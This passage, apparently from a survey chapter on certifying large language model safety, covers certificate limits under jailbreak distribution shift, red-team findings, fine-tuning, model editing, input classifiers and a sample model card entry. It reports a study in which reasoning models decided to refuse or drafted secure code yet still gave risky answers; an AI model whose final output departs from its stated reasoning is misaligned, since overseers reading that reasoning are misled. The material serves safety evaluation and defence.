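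The prompts must also keep coming from the same distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states this condition for certificates about the judges. The distribution may include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. But a new kind of jailbreak changes the distribution, and the certificate no longer applies.

### Responding to a partial list

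Developers often learn of failures from a red team, a group of testers who try to provoke them. The team's list of findings under-approximates the failing set, meaning that it can miss failures. Nobody has proved anything about the prompts outside the list, so a patch or filter that covers the whole list gives no bound on the remaining failures. The list doesn't yield a failure rate either, because the testers looked for failures instead of sampling at random. To bound the failure rate, the developer has to test the changed model on fresh prompts sampled from a stated distribution.

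For large models, the counterpart of retraining is fine-tuning on the harmful responses that a search finds. The search by Nazeri and colleagues produces such responses, but its bounds apply only to the weights from before fine-tuning. Progress on one kind of harm is also weak evidence of progress on another. Qwen2.5-14B was risky on 262 toxicity prompts, while two next-generation models were risky on 54 and 93. For insecure code, the count fell only from 120 to 103 and 97. The models differ in more than their safety training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

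For large models, the counterpart of patching is editing the model directly. In the small clinical networks, a wrong edit to one parameter did widespread damage, and nobody can check every input to a large model for such damage. Proofs at this scale are still narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a constructed component in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only for one behaviour, closing quotation marks, on a declared set of prompts. The paper includes a counterexample outside that set, and the model's original mechanism for the task remains in place beside the new component.

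The only measure of the edited model's general quality was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text on average and so can hide local damage. For example, if an edit made the correct token ten times less probable at one position in 1,000, perplexity would rise by only 0.23%. Developers should therefore also test an edited model on prompts close to the edit and on unrelated tasks.

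For large models, restricting use is the equivalent of narrowing the domain. In the tests above, a developer who allowed only prompts that BEAVER certified as safe would keep 47% of the toxicity prompts for Qwen3-4B but only one in 300 for Llama-3.3-70B. Restricting who may use the model and for what purpose is more practical. That lowers exposure without making any prompt safer, and it works only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the restrictions and filters.

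Refusals and input classifiers serve as abstention for large models. A small classifier can screen prompts before a large model receives them, and a verifier can check the classifier. For the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, the best tools proved 418 of 1,080 queries and found counterexamples for the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, but a developer still can't treat the boxes that contain them as safe.

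A model's decision to refuse is not fully reliable either. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled written reasoning from two models that reason before they answer. When the reasoning on a toxicity prompt ended in a decision to refuse, the answer was still risky in 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. When the reasoning in the coding task contained a secure draft, the answer was still risky in 22% and 49% of cases. A filter that reads only the reasoning would miss these failures, so the final answer needs its own check.

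Acceptance takes the form of a *system card* or *model card*, a document in which the developer describes a model's tests and remaining risks. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest including a certified rate of risky prompts for each test and prompt distribution. An entry based on their results could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
| Prompts | Requests to continue a provocative text, combined with adversarial instructions |
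| Test for harm | A score of at least 0.5 from the toxicity classifier Detoxify |
| Settings | Temperature 1, at most 32 tokens |
| Result | 54 prompts risky, 142 safe, 104 undecided |
| Share of risky prompts, with 95% confidence | Between 14% and about 58% |
| Not covered | Other prompts, longer responses, other settings, and toxic text that the classifier misses |

A company that wants to use the model can download the weights and recompute the entry for the prompts it expects. Outsiders usually can't do this for a model available only through its developer's servers, because BEAVER needs next-token probabilities.
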